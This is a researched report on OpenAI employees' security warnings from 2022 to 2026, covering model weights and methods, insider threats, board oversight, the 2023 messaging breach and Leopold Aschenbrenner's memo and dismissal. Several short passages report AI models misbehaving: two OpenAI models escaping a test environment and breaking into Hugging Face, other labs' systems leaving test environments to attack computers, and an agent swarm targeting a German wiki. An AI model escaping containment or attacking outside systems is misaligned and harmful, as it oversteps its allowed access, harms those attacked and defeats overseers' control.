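# OpenAI staff warnings about security, 2022–2026: the November 2026 report and the incidents behind it

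## The November 2026 report and the ideas needed to read it

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The news agency published the report on 3 November 2026, relying on five people familiar with the matter. They said that staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board of directors, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with rivals such as Google and Anthropic. The story was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, which did not surprise some former employees. The longer text in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years,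 sources say* (2026) includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann, who said that few organisations attract as many attacks and that the company spends heavily on its defences.

### What a thief could want

The employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get "sensitive information" about OpenAI's technology relatively easily. That phrase covers things that differ widely in size and in where they are kept, and a control that works well for one can be useless for another.

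Model weights are the numerical values that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines or retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in. The weights make a very large file. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its leading models, but one trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. The file has to be on the servers that train and run the model, and hardly anyone needs a copy anywhere else.

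Both facts help the defender. The company can guard a small number of places closely, encrypt the file, and cap the rate at which data may flow out. At one gigabit per second a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second it would take about six months, which leaves plenty of time for somebody to notice. (In practice the cap cannot be that tight, because the same servers have to send answers to customers, and a thief could compress the file first. The principle survives both complications.)

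Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, such as how to filter the data, which settings keep a big training run stable, and which promising ideas failed. A ten-page design note might be 50 kilobytes, which would pass through that same one-megabit connection in under half a second. A researcher who understands the method does not need the note. The company cannot simply lock the material away, because the people working on the next model have to know what worked on the last one.

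So protecting methods mostly means deciding who gets to learn them. According to AINews, which relayed a Financial Times report, OpenAI did this while developing its o1 model, when only cleared staff could discuss certain projects, even in shared office space. A thief with the methods still needs chips, data and engineers to use them. But a good method can carry over to later models, while stolen weights go out of date. A state with a large AI industry would probably gain more from the methods, and a group with little computing power would probably gain more from the weights.

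The information to protect also includes plans and conversations, such as release dates, negotiations, what executives intend to tell a minister, and technical methods that people discuss aloud. If this information isn't in a file, encryption and access lists can't protect it. Anyone within earshot can overhear it, and a hidden microphone can record it. The charge in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) concerns such a device. Defences against eavesdropping are physical, such as locked meeting rooms, badge records, cameras and searches for hidden devices.

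### Operational security, insiders and access

Operational security, the term in the Reuters headline, means the everyday practices that keep an organisation's sensitive information from people who should not have it. One example is wiping the whiteboard after a meeting about an unreleased model. Operational security is different from the security of the company's products. In July 2024, an engineer named Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption (Fortune, 2024). That flaw exposed customers' chats but revealed nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

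An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it, or that an attacker takes over that person's account. For example, an engineer who has accepted a job at a rival might copy design documents in their final week. An attacker might instead try to take over an account through spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people, often to get their passwords. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) mentions a spear phishing campaign against the company's employees. In both cases, a valid account opens files it has permission to open, so the two are hard to tell apart in a computer's logs and a firewall doesn't help against either.

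Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. For example, someone who maintains ChatGPT's billing page can read the billing code but not the code that trains models. The rule limits how much anyone can steal through a single account, but it does not stop an insider from stealing. AINews describes a version of the rule for networks, under which OpenAI staff need explicit approval before making an external connection.

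A coding agent is an AI program that reads, searches and changes code by itself, using the access of the account it runs under. If an employee's account can read everything, an agent running under it can too, and it reads much faster.

These measures slow people down, because they have to wait for permissions and cannot browse a colleague's work for ideas. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne noted that extra layers of security can delay the development of AI. Much of the dispute between the employees and management is about how much delay is worth accepting. A reader can think OpenAI got that wrong and still accept that the right amount of delay was not obvious in 2022.

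### Where security meets AI safety

The Reuters report uses "security" to mean keeping people out, whereas AI safety means keeping models from doing harm. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a model that is perfectly guarded against theft may still help a user build a weapon.

Security and safety work overlap in the test environment, an isolated computer system where staff run and measure a model before release. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to ask it to try, so the environment must contain a capable attacker that starts on the inside. Security engineers build that containment, and the people responsible for safety depend on it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of such an environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face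 breach* (2026) said the episode raised the broader question of whether test environments can keep up with models that are getting better at finding security flaws. Like an insider, a model under test has some access for good reasons, and the risk is that it uses that access to get more.

Theft also connects the two subjects. A developer can monitor how customers use its model and cut off those who abuse it, but it can't do either with a stolen copy.

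### Who runs OpenAI, and what its board can do

Sam Altman is the chief executive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an August 2026 report in The Verge that Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, now runs day-to-day operations. Other reporting is consistent with this. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reports that Brockman took charge of the ChatGPT business in July. In November, Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, covered the appointment of a new head of corporate affairs, who also reports to Brockman.

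Two boards sit above them. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement the company announced on 28 October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must pursue a stated mission and weigh the interests of others besides its shareholders. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time.

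That is formally a strong kind of control, but in practice mostly the same people sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman is a director of each. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has a vote only at the Foundation and observes the Group's board. The same is true of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in September 2026.

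A company's board supervises the executives who run its security, and it can overrule or remove them. An employee who takes a complaint to the board is therefore appealing to a higher authority than management, though OpenAI's chief executive is also a board member.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct responsibility, and its powers have grown in stages. When the board created it on 28 May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone joined in June. He is a former Army general who led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). In September, Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and it gained authority to delay a model's launch until its safety concerns were met (Fortune,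 2024).

The 2025 restructuring kept the committee with the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, as saying the committee may now demand mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit release.

The committee has used some of this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay. The group also points out that all the members are part-time directors, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

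It is less clear how much authority the committee has over operational security. The Foundation describes it as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The agreement with California's Attorney General, which Not For Private Gain quotes, is narrower and covers practices "with respect to model development and deployment". A decision to release a model clearly falls under that wording, but a conference room lock or a rule about who may read which code may not. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides what is covered. In any case, holding back a model is an indirect way to get access permissions fixed.

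The date of a warning matters for the same reason. The board had no security committee before May 2024. Most of its directors also left after it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, so earlier warnings went to a largely different board.

### Timeline, 2022 to November 2026

- **2022, before ChatGPT:** Some employees raise security concerns internally, according to Reuters.
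- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **Early 2023:** A hacker gets into OpenAI's internal messaging system.
- **April 2023:** OpenAI tells its staff about the breach, according to Fortune.
- **28 May 2024:** The board forms the Safety and Security Committee.
- **4 July 2024:** The New York Times makes the 2023 breach public.
- **September 2024:** Altman leaves the committee.
- **17 September 2024:** William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testifies to a US Senate subcommittee.
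- **26 March 2025:** OpenAI raises its top payment to outsiders who report security flaws.
- **July 2025:** The Financial Times reports tighter access rules at OpenAI.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI announces its new corporate structure.
- **July 2026:** Outside researchers reach OpenAI's code.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.
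- **26 August 2026:** OpenAI publishes a technical report on the Hugging Face breach.
- **29 September 2026:** Staff emails about model testing come to light in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).
- **About 30 September 2026:** OpenAI staff find the recording device, by the dating in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).
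- **9 October 2026:** Federal agents arrest an OpenAI engineer.
- **13 October 2026:** The US Department of Justice announces the charge.
- **2 November 2026:** OpenAI announces a new security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).
- **3 November 2026:** Reuters publishes its report on the employees' warnings.

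## What the sources said about warnings to leaders and the board

Reuters did not name its sources. Five people described the warnings and how widely staff could read code and research documents. Three described a lack of regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. Two described a recent change of course, and one of them gave a figure about engineers. The table follows AsiaOne's wording where possible.

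| Claim | People behind it | Period | OpenAI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some staff raised security concerns internally | Five | Before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 | Nothing specific to Reuters; in 2024 its head of security said investment began years before ChatGPT |
| Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board | Five | Undated | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Some came away concluding that management focused more on keeping pace with competitors than on security | Five, describing what "some staffers" concluded | Undated | Heavy investment, and recent actions that show the security programme working |
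| Outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information with relative ease | Five, relaying what the workers argued | Undated | OpenAI is a major target and defends itself against insiders, criminals and states |
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work | Five | Undated | Much of the most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls |
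| Research documents on GitHub and Slack left crucial information within reach of a motivated thief | Five | "In the past" | Access to sensitive work is now restricted; one of the sources agrees |
| Internal tools for testing models did not get regular security reviews | Three | Past | Reviews are now regular |
| OpenAI has begun to change its strategy, with the product executive Thibault Sottiaux in charge of securing internal systems | Two | Recent | Consistent with the "recent actions" in its statement |
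| Sottiaux moved a quarter of production engineers to security work | One | August 2026 | A quarter of product engineers took part in a security sprint |

Reuters wrote that staff raised concerns "internally" before ChatGPT's launch. In a separate sentence, it wrote that employees went to top leaders and the board, but it gave no date. EconoTimes combined the two claims and put the approach to the board before the launch. That may be right, but Reuters's wording doesn't establish it. The timing matters because most of the 2022 directors had left the board by the end of November 2023.

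The mention of Anthropic is a small hint that some of these conversations came later. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first public chatbot in March 2023. Few people in 2022 would have listed it beside Google as a company OpenAI had to keep up with. But the sources were speaking in 2026 and may have named the companies that come to mind now.

Other retellings also made the story sound more certain than it was. *窃听门本可避免？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, did not mention that the figure for reassigned engineers came from a single person. The question in its headline, whether OpenAI could have avoided the bugging of its conference room, implies a causal link that nobody has shown.

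Although that figure comes from a single source, it is among the best supported claims in the table because it can be checked against OpenAI's own account. OpenAI has said that 25% of its product engineers took part in its previous security sprint, a short period in which engineers leave their usual work to find and fix flaws. "Product" and "production" engineers may not be quite the same group, but the fraction matches.

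### OpenAI's reply

Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' concerns and their view that management had not acted on them. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that OpenAI invests heavily in a security programme to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. She described protecting the company's technology, data and people as a responsibility it takes seriously and "a matter of national importance". She said OpenAI's recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively", and that the company would keep strengthening its defences as technology and threats change.

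Widmann's account of where OpenAI stands now is reasonable, but the employees were mostly complaining about earlier years. A company can spend heavily on security in 2026 after spending too little in 2022, and even one that spends heavily throughout can leave a particular gap open because closing it would annoy researchers. Widmann gave no spending figures and did not list the recent actions she meant.

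Widmann's point about being a target helps to explain why even a careful company would have incidents. It also makes the employees' worry about foreign governments more reasonable, since she agrees with them that states are trying to get in.

OpenAI was more specific about the technical claims, saying that its main code repository does not hold all of its code or the critical details of its models, and that the model weights are stored elsewhere. If this is right, an outsider such as a foreign government that got into the repository could have learned a good deal about how the company builds its models without being able to copy one. The employees' phrase "sensitive information" is broad enough to cover that.

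OpenAI's answers about documents and reviews describe current practice, while the sources described past practice, so both can be accurate. An organisation that now reviews its internal tools regularly may well have started because somebody complained. In that case, the warnings were justified and management eventually acted on them.

The closest on-record answer to the complaints about the early period predates the Reuters report. In a 2024 article carried by The Star, Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT." Reuters' sources complained that the security effort was inadequate and that leaders had other priorities. Knight's statement would count against a claim that OpenAI had no security effort in 2022, which the sources did not make.

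Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, had conceded a little more five weeks before Widmann's reply, in a response to The New York Times for its September report on employee warnings. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, Pusateri said that OpenAI takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that the company recognised it had to improve faster and had slowed some AI development. The slowdown is some evidence against the idea that management will never slow down for the sake of security, though it came after a serious incident and years after the first warnings.

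### How much weight unnamed sources can bear

The Reuters journalists knew who their five sources were and could ask how each of them knew what they claimed. Readers know only that the sources were "familiar with the matter", which could describe an engineer who explained the problem to a director in person or someone who heard about the meeting secondhand.

Five people are much stronger evidence than one if they learned things separately, but they are closer to one source if they all heard the story from the same colleague. How likely that is depends on the claim. Anyone who worked with OpenAI's code would know first-hand whether they could open files from unrelated projects, so five people saying they could is strong evidence. Very few people would have been present for a conversation with the board, so some of the five probably learned of it second-hand.

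People with a grievance are also more likely to talk. Some employees leave on bad terms, and some join competitors. A former employee who argued for tighter controls and lost has a reason to remember the argument as clearer than it was. Hindsight adds to this, because the former employees who said the recording device did not surprise them were speaking after OpenAI had found it. Reuters does not say how many there were, and former staff who had thought security was fine would have had little to tell a reporter.

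But at least one of the five said, in OpenAI's favour, that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A source interested only in damaging the company would probably have left that out. The two people who described the new security effort also reported something to management's credit, although Reuters does not make clear whether they were among the five.

Fear of losing a job is a more ordinary explanation for anonymity. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. There is no evidence that any of the three spoke to Reuters, but anyone at OpenAI who was considering talking to a journalist that month had a new reason to stay anonymous.

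An employee who keeps a private copy of an internal warning, to prove later that they gave it, may be breaking a rule that good operational security requires. As the company tightens its controls, it becomes harder for staff to show that the controls were once loose. So the absence of leaked memos is weaker evidence against the five people's accounts than it would be at a company with nothing to protect.

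An earlier Reuters story, about a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that had targeted a German wiki, offers a rough test of how reliable unnamed OpenAI employees are. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and later denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees. It did not say when it had learned of the attack.

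So the employees were right that the event had happened, but their account of how management behaved remained in dispute. OpenAI's denial covered only lawyers, although the employees had spoken of executives. This is only one case, but it seems sensible to place more confidence in the November report's descriptions of how OpenAI stored code and documents than in its descriptions of what executives cared about.

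### The conclusion about management's priorities

Some staff "came away" thinking management cared more about competitors, an impression that could be sincere but wrong. For example, an engineer might ask for a six-month overhaul of access permissions. Executives might spend the money on guarding the model weights instead, and not tell the engineer because that project is confidential. The engineer would see no change and could wrongly conclude that management didn't care about security.

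Leaders might also have judged in 2022 that OpenAI had less worth stealing. Reuters says AI became a strategic asset for the United States after ChatGPT's launch. Security that seemed tolerable for a research lab could have become inadequate within a year without anyone deciding to neglect it. If so, the employees who objected early deserve credit for foresight, and management's mistake was reacting slowly.

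If executives repeatedly turn down security work and cite release dates as the reason, staff can reasonably infer that releases come first, even if no executive admits it. The New York Times reported a similar exchange in September 2026, in which two employees emailed concerns and executives answered that model tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. That exchange concerned testing in 2026, so it can't confirm what happened in 2022, but it makes the earlier impression more believable.

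Some people have made similar judgements under their own names. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders can't give up speed for security. According to 杨, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a lab that had grown extremely fast over four years and was more eager to beat its rivals than to harden its infrastructure. DePue was writing about the industry's leaders in general, and Saxe was judging from outside. Neither claimed to have seen an OpenAI executive reject a particular warning.

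Reuters gives no memo, date or named executive for most of the warnings. Employees told the Times that in 2026 Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Reuters' phrase "top OpenAI leaders" might mean any of these three, or people who have since left.

Radar Digital also notes, correctly, that the accounts do not show that the problems led to a leak or establish that all of the old warnings went unanswered. But a theft could have gone unnoticed, because copying a document leaves the original in place. The public might not hear about a theft that OpenAI did notice, either. The company kept its 2023 breach private for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it.

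### Records that could confirm the claims

Most of the claims concern things that would have left records inside OpenAI, so a court, a regulator or a cooperative company could check them. Different claims would need different evidence:

- For the warnings before ChatGPT, a message, document or engineering ticket dated before 30 November 2022 would be enough. A former employee willing to describe their own warning by name would also help a good deal.
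- For the approach to the board, the best evidence would be minutes, meeting papers or correspondence with directors. A director from the period could also confirm it. One approach already has a name attached, since the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a security memo in 2023.
- For management's priorities, written replies to the warnings would be more useful than further recollections. Yearly figures for security staff and spending would help too, as would a list of security projects that executives postponed and the reasons they gave.
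- For the claim that outsiders could get in with relative ease, the direct evidence would be the results of penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack it. A successful break-in is also evidence, but only about the defences on the day it happened. The access that outside researchers gained in July 2026 says little about 2022.
- For the claims about code and documents, investigators could look up the permission settings on a given date and count how many accounts could open each project. Access logs would then show how many people actually did.
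- For the missing reviews, OpenAI could publish the dates on which it reviewed each internal tool and what it fixed afterwards.
- For the change of strategy, staffing records would show how many engineers moved, for how long, and whether they went back to their old work.

The summaries describe the gap in reviews differently. EconoTimes reports the sources as saying that OpenAI did not regularly review the internal environments where it tests models. Radar Digital reports them as saying that changes researchers made to the testing tools did not always go through regular reviews. A company could inspect an environment every quarter and still miss a risky change that a researcher made the day after an inspection. OpenAI says reviews are now regular, which would resolve the first problem more easily than the second.

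### What the controls would have cost

Management had to weigh security against other work. Reuters' sources said that extra controls take engineering time and slow the work down. If a quarter of a company's engineers spend four weeks on security, the company loses about one week of its whole engineering staff's ordinary output. It also loses the time people spend waiting for permissions.

Reuters also reported that the comparatively open research practices at AI companies help them recruit and encourage creative work. Someone with several job offers may well prefer the lab where they can read all the research. If a lab restricts access to protect its existing methods, the people who would have developed its next ones could join a competitor instead.

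These drawbacks are easy to see, and the people affected will complain. A good control prevents thefts, but nobody can point to the thefts it prevented. Executives who respond mainly to visible problems will therefore tend to invest too little in security, even if they aren't hostile to the people asking for it. This seems a more likely explanation for what the five people described than outright indifference, although the evidence can't rule indifference out.

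The sources also said that added security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. It could, for example, slow product releases and hold back revenue while investors are deciding what the companies are worth. But the plans are also a reason to fix security problems early, because a company selling shares in the United States has to describe its material risks to investors, and a serious theft during the sale would probably do more damage than a few delayed products.

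### How Google and Anthropic come into it

In their complaint, the employees described Google and Anthropic as the competitors that management was trying to keep pace with. They did not say that either company protected its secrets better than OpenAI did.

There is reason to doubt that OpenAI's security problems were unusual. *Funcionários da OpenAI alertaram por anos sobre falhas de segurança nos sistemas* (Antonelli, 2026) opens with cases of improper access and intrusion at all three companies, as signs of how hard it is to protect AI research. In 杨's retelling, The New York Times noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had each disclosed that their own AI systems had left test environments and attacked other computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longstanding critic of its approach to safety, told the Times that OpenAI's controls were poor but that other AI companies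 were hardly better.

Those incidents aren't a fair basis for ranking the companies on security, because a lab that looks harder for intrusions will find more of them, and a lab that discloses more will look worse than one that keeps quiet. A fair comparison would need the same measurements at each company, such as the share of staff who can read unreleased research and how long known flaws go unfixed.

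## The 2023 theft of internal messages and the memo to the board

At least one named employee, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned OpenAI's board about security. He wrote a memo about the company's security in 2023 and later passed it to directors. A hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messages early that year. The New York Times described both events in July 2024, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

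### The break-in

Two people familiar with the incident told The Times, on condition of anonymity, that the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

OpenAI has since confirmed the outline of the incident. In Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024), the company said that the hacker was a private individual with no government affiliation, that the break-in did not affect any source code repositories, and that it had fixed the flaw. None of these accounts explains what the flaw was, how long the hacker had access or how many messages the hacker read. The statement about repositories is probably right, but it depends on how complete OpenAI's logs were at the time.

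Executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* that the company had shared the matter with "our board and employees last year".

Some retellings get these details wrong. Business Insider wrongly reported that OpenAI told no one about the theft and that Aschenbrenner was a former board member. The Blaze dated the hack to April, the month of the staff meeting. The Star's shorter copy of the Times article leaves out the words about informing the board, so its readers could easily conclude that directors first heard of the break-in from Aschenbrenner.

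### Why OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI

According to the two sources, executives kept the theft from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual who was not working for a foreign government. OpenAI did not report the theft to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

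The reasoning about customers follows the law fairly closely, and OpenAI probably had no duty to announce the theft. US states require companies to notify people whose personal data is stolen, but those laws generally do not cover a company's own research. Public companies have had to report serious cyber incidents to investors since December 2023, but OpenAI was private and the theft happened earlier.

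The decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend. A report to the bureau need not become public, and its agents can compare an intruder's methods and servers with those of hackers they already follow. OpenAI may well have been right that this hacker was acting alone, but the two sources and the company's later statement all repeat a single internal judgement, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company checked it. Even a hacker acting alone can sell stolen material to a government.

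Executives had some grounds for thinking the stakes were low. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that even her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had it. That argument is weaker for methods, which remain useful after any single model is obsolete.

In *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called on Congress to require companies to report breaches, to penalise negligent security and to have outsiders audit AI companies regularly. Describing a flaw publicly helps other attackers until the company repairs it, but OpenAI said it had repaired this one, so an announcement would have given them little help. In October 2026, Nolan wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

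The delay also suggests that OpenAI's staff can keep secrets. Executives announced the theft at a company-wide meeting, but it took about fifteen months for a newspaper to report it. A warning that only a handful of people knew about could plausibly have stayed inside the company much longer.

### What chat messages are worth to a thief

Stolen messages are harder to use than stolen weights, which are already a working model, because the thief has to work out what the messages mean and then build something with the knowledge. But researchers write things in chat that they would never publish, and a lot of it is about what failed. Suppose a lab is choosing among ten ways of training a model, and a proper test of each costs $2 million. A competitor who read in a stolen message that seven of them don't work could save up to $14 million without seeing any code.

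The timing may have made these messages more valuable than usual. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and declined to disclose its size or training method in the technical report. The model had finished its main training in 2022, according to Aschenbrenner, so employees were probably discussing it often in early 2023. Nobody has said publicly that the hacker read those discussions, but they could have included the details OpenAI withheld.

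Stolen messages also help hackers with the next break-in. They show who works on what and how colleagues write to one another, which makes a spear phishing email more convincing. State hackers consider correspondence worth stealing. In June 2024 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks and had mainly taken email.

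Chat messages are fragmentary, though, and a line like "The new schedule fixed it" is worthless to someone who doesn't have the schedule. The technology site TechCrunch, as relayed by The Blaze, judged the stolen material minor compared with models in progress, internal systems and secret roadmaps. That ranking seems right, but OpenAI used to keep research documents on Slack, a workplace chat program, according to the Reuters sources cited by AsiaOne. If staff were already doing that in early 2023, an intruder in the messaging system might have found design notes as well as conversation.

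### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his fullest account of the memo to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him. In the memo, he argued that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. According to the Times, he was particularly concerned about the Chinese government.

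He also said that OpenAI could not protect its key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company. The concern is an insider threat, meaning a foreign spy employed there. Neither side has published the memo, so it is hard to judge whether its proposed measures were reasonable or what they would have cost.

By his account, he first gave the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly said it was helpful. After what he calls a major security incident a few weeks later, he shared it with a couple of board members. Within days it was clear to him that leaders were very unhappy. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he said, which suggests he heard about the directors' reaction second-hand.

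HR then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi called both charges totally absurd.

OpenAI may have had legitimate concerns about the memo's wording. Federal and California law forbid the company to turn people away because of their nationality, and a clumsily worded memo about Chinese spying could have alarmed colleagues or the company's lawyers. Aschenbrenner concedes that he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic, but he says OpenAI warned him for going to the board. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, then pointed out that the board is supposed to make sure OpenAI follows its mission. Directors can't do that job well if they hear about problems only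 from the managers responsible for them.

It is unclear which incident prompted Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. The Times and OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, both took it to be the theft of messages, but Bourgeois objected that the company had addressed that incident and told the board about it before he joined. His own account supports her on the dates. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, he was just short of his "cliff", the date when a new employee's first shares become theirs, usually a year after starting. That would put his arrival in spring 2023 at the earliest, after the theft.

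But he says he had already written the memo, as an employee, when the incident happened, so he was probably talking about a later one. A footnote to Patel's transcript says that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant, but doesn't identify the one he did mean. If OpenAI had a second major security incident around that time, neither he nor the company identified it in these exchanges.

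The date also determines which board he wrote to. OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, and he was one of its first members. A memo from the second half of that year could have gone to either the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November or the largely new board that followed.

### The dismissal in April 2024

The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It relied on one unnamed source and could not establish what either had leaked. Hemmadi (2024) relayed the report on 12 April in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

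The document at issue was separate from the security memo. It discussed preparations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do.

| Question | Aschenbrenner's account | OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did he leak? | A brainstorming document, which he sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster | Its statement to the Times did not describe the leak. He says the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 |
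| Was sharing it unusual? | No, staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time | It treated the sharing as a leak, he says |
| Was he open with investigators? | He did not at first remember who had received a document more than six months old | It told him he had been unforthcoming, he says |
| Did the security memo matter? | The company told him his earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him and not just warning him | His security concerns "did not lead to his separation" |
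| Was security as weak as he said? | Yes, and leaders did not give it priority when it required serious resources | It disagrees with how he describes its security |

Much of OpenAI's side in the table comes from Aschenbrenner, because the company has said little. It did not respond to Transformer's questions for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals for legal reasons, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

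Aschenbrenner has a decent case on the leak itself. As Transformer noted, OpenAI had already said publicly in July 2023 that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years, or by 2027. But a public research target is different from an internal plan for when AGI will arrive, which a company might reasonably want to keep private. His redaction shows that he took some care, but also that the original contained something secret and that he was deciding for himself what to remove.

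The two accounts of the memo's role may differ less than they seem to. Bourgeois said that the employee's concerns did not lead to his dismissal. The employee says that he was fired rather than given a second warning because he had already been warned for taking those concerns to the board. OpenAI could accept his version and still maintain that it had punished him for going to the board, not for the concerns themselves. That distinction would do little to reassure another employee who was thinking of writing to a director.

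OpenAI may have had other motives for firing Aschenbrenner. He says a company lawyer asked him whether the superalignment team was loyal and what he had been doing when the board dismissed Altman. He was one of the few employees who did not sign the staff letter during that crisis. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI also fired Izmailov, and no public evidence connects Izmailov with a warning about security. So even if the leak was a pretext, the memo may not have been the real reason.

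Aschenbrenner says OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. His refusal is good evidence that he cared about speaking freely but weaker evidence that he is right, particularly as he was also publicly arguing for much tighter security at AI labs.

A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that remaining staff could no longer tell what was allowed. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about his document. OpenAI may have twice enforced rules it had not made clear, but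 people who lose their jobs for breaking a rule also have a motive to call it unclear. And if OpenAI took Aschenbrenner's memo seriously, it would presumably have become stricter about sending internal documents to outsiders.

### How far the case supports the 2026 report

Reuters' sources said in 2026 that employees had taken security concerns to the board. The memo makes that claim considerably more believable, because OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that Aschenbrenner had raised concerns while he worked there. His complaint about priorities also resembles theirs. He told Patel that leaders would call security their number one priority but not act accordingly when that required serious money or trade-offs. The Times reported that news of the break-in led others at the company to question how seriously it was treating security.

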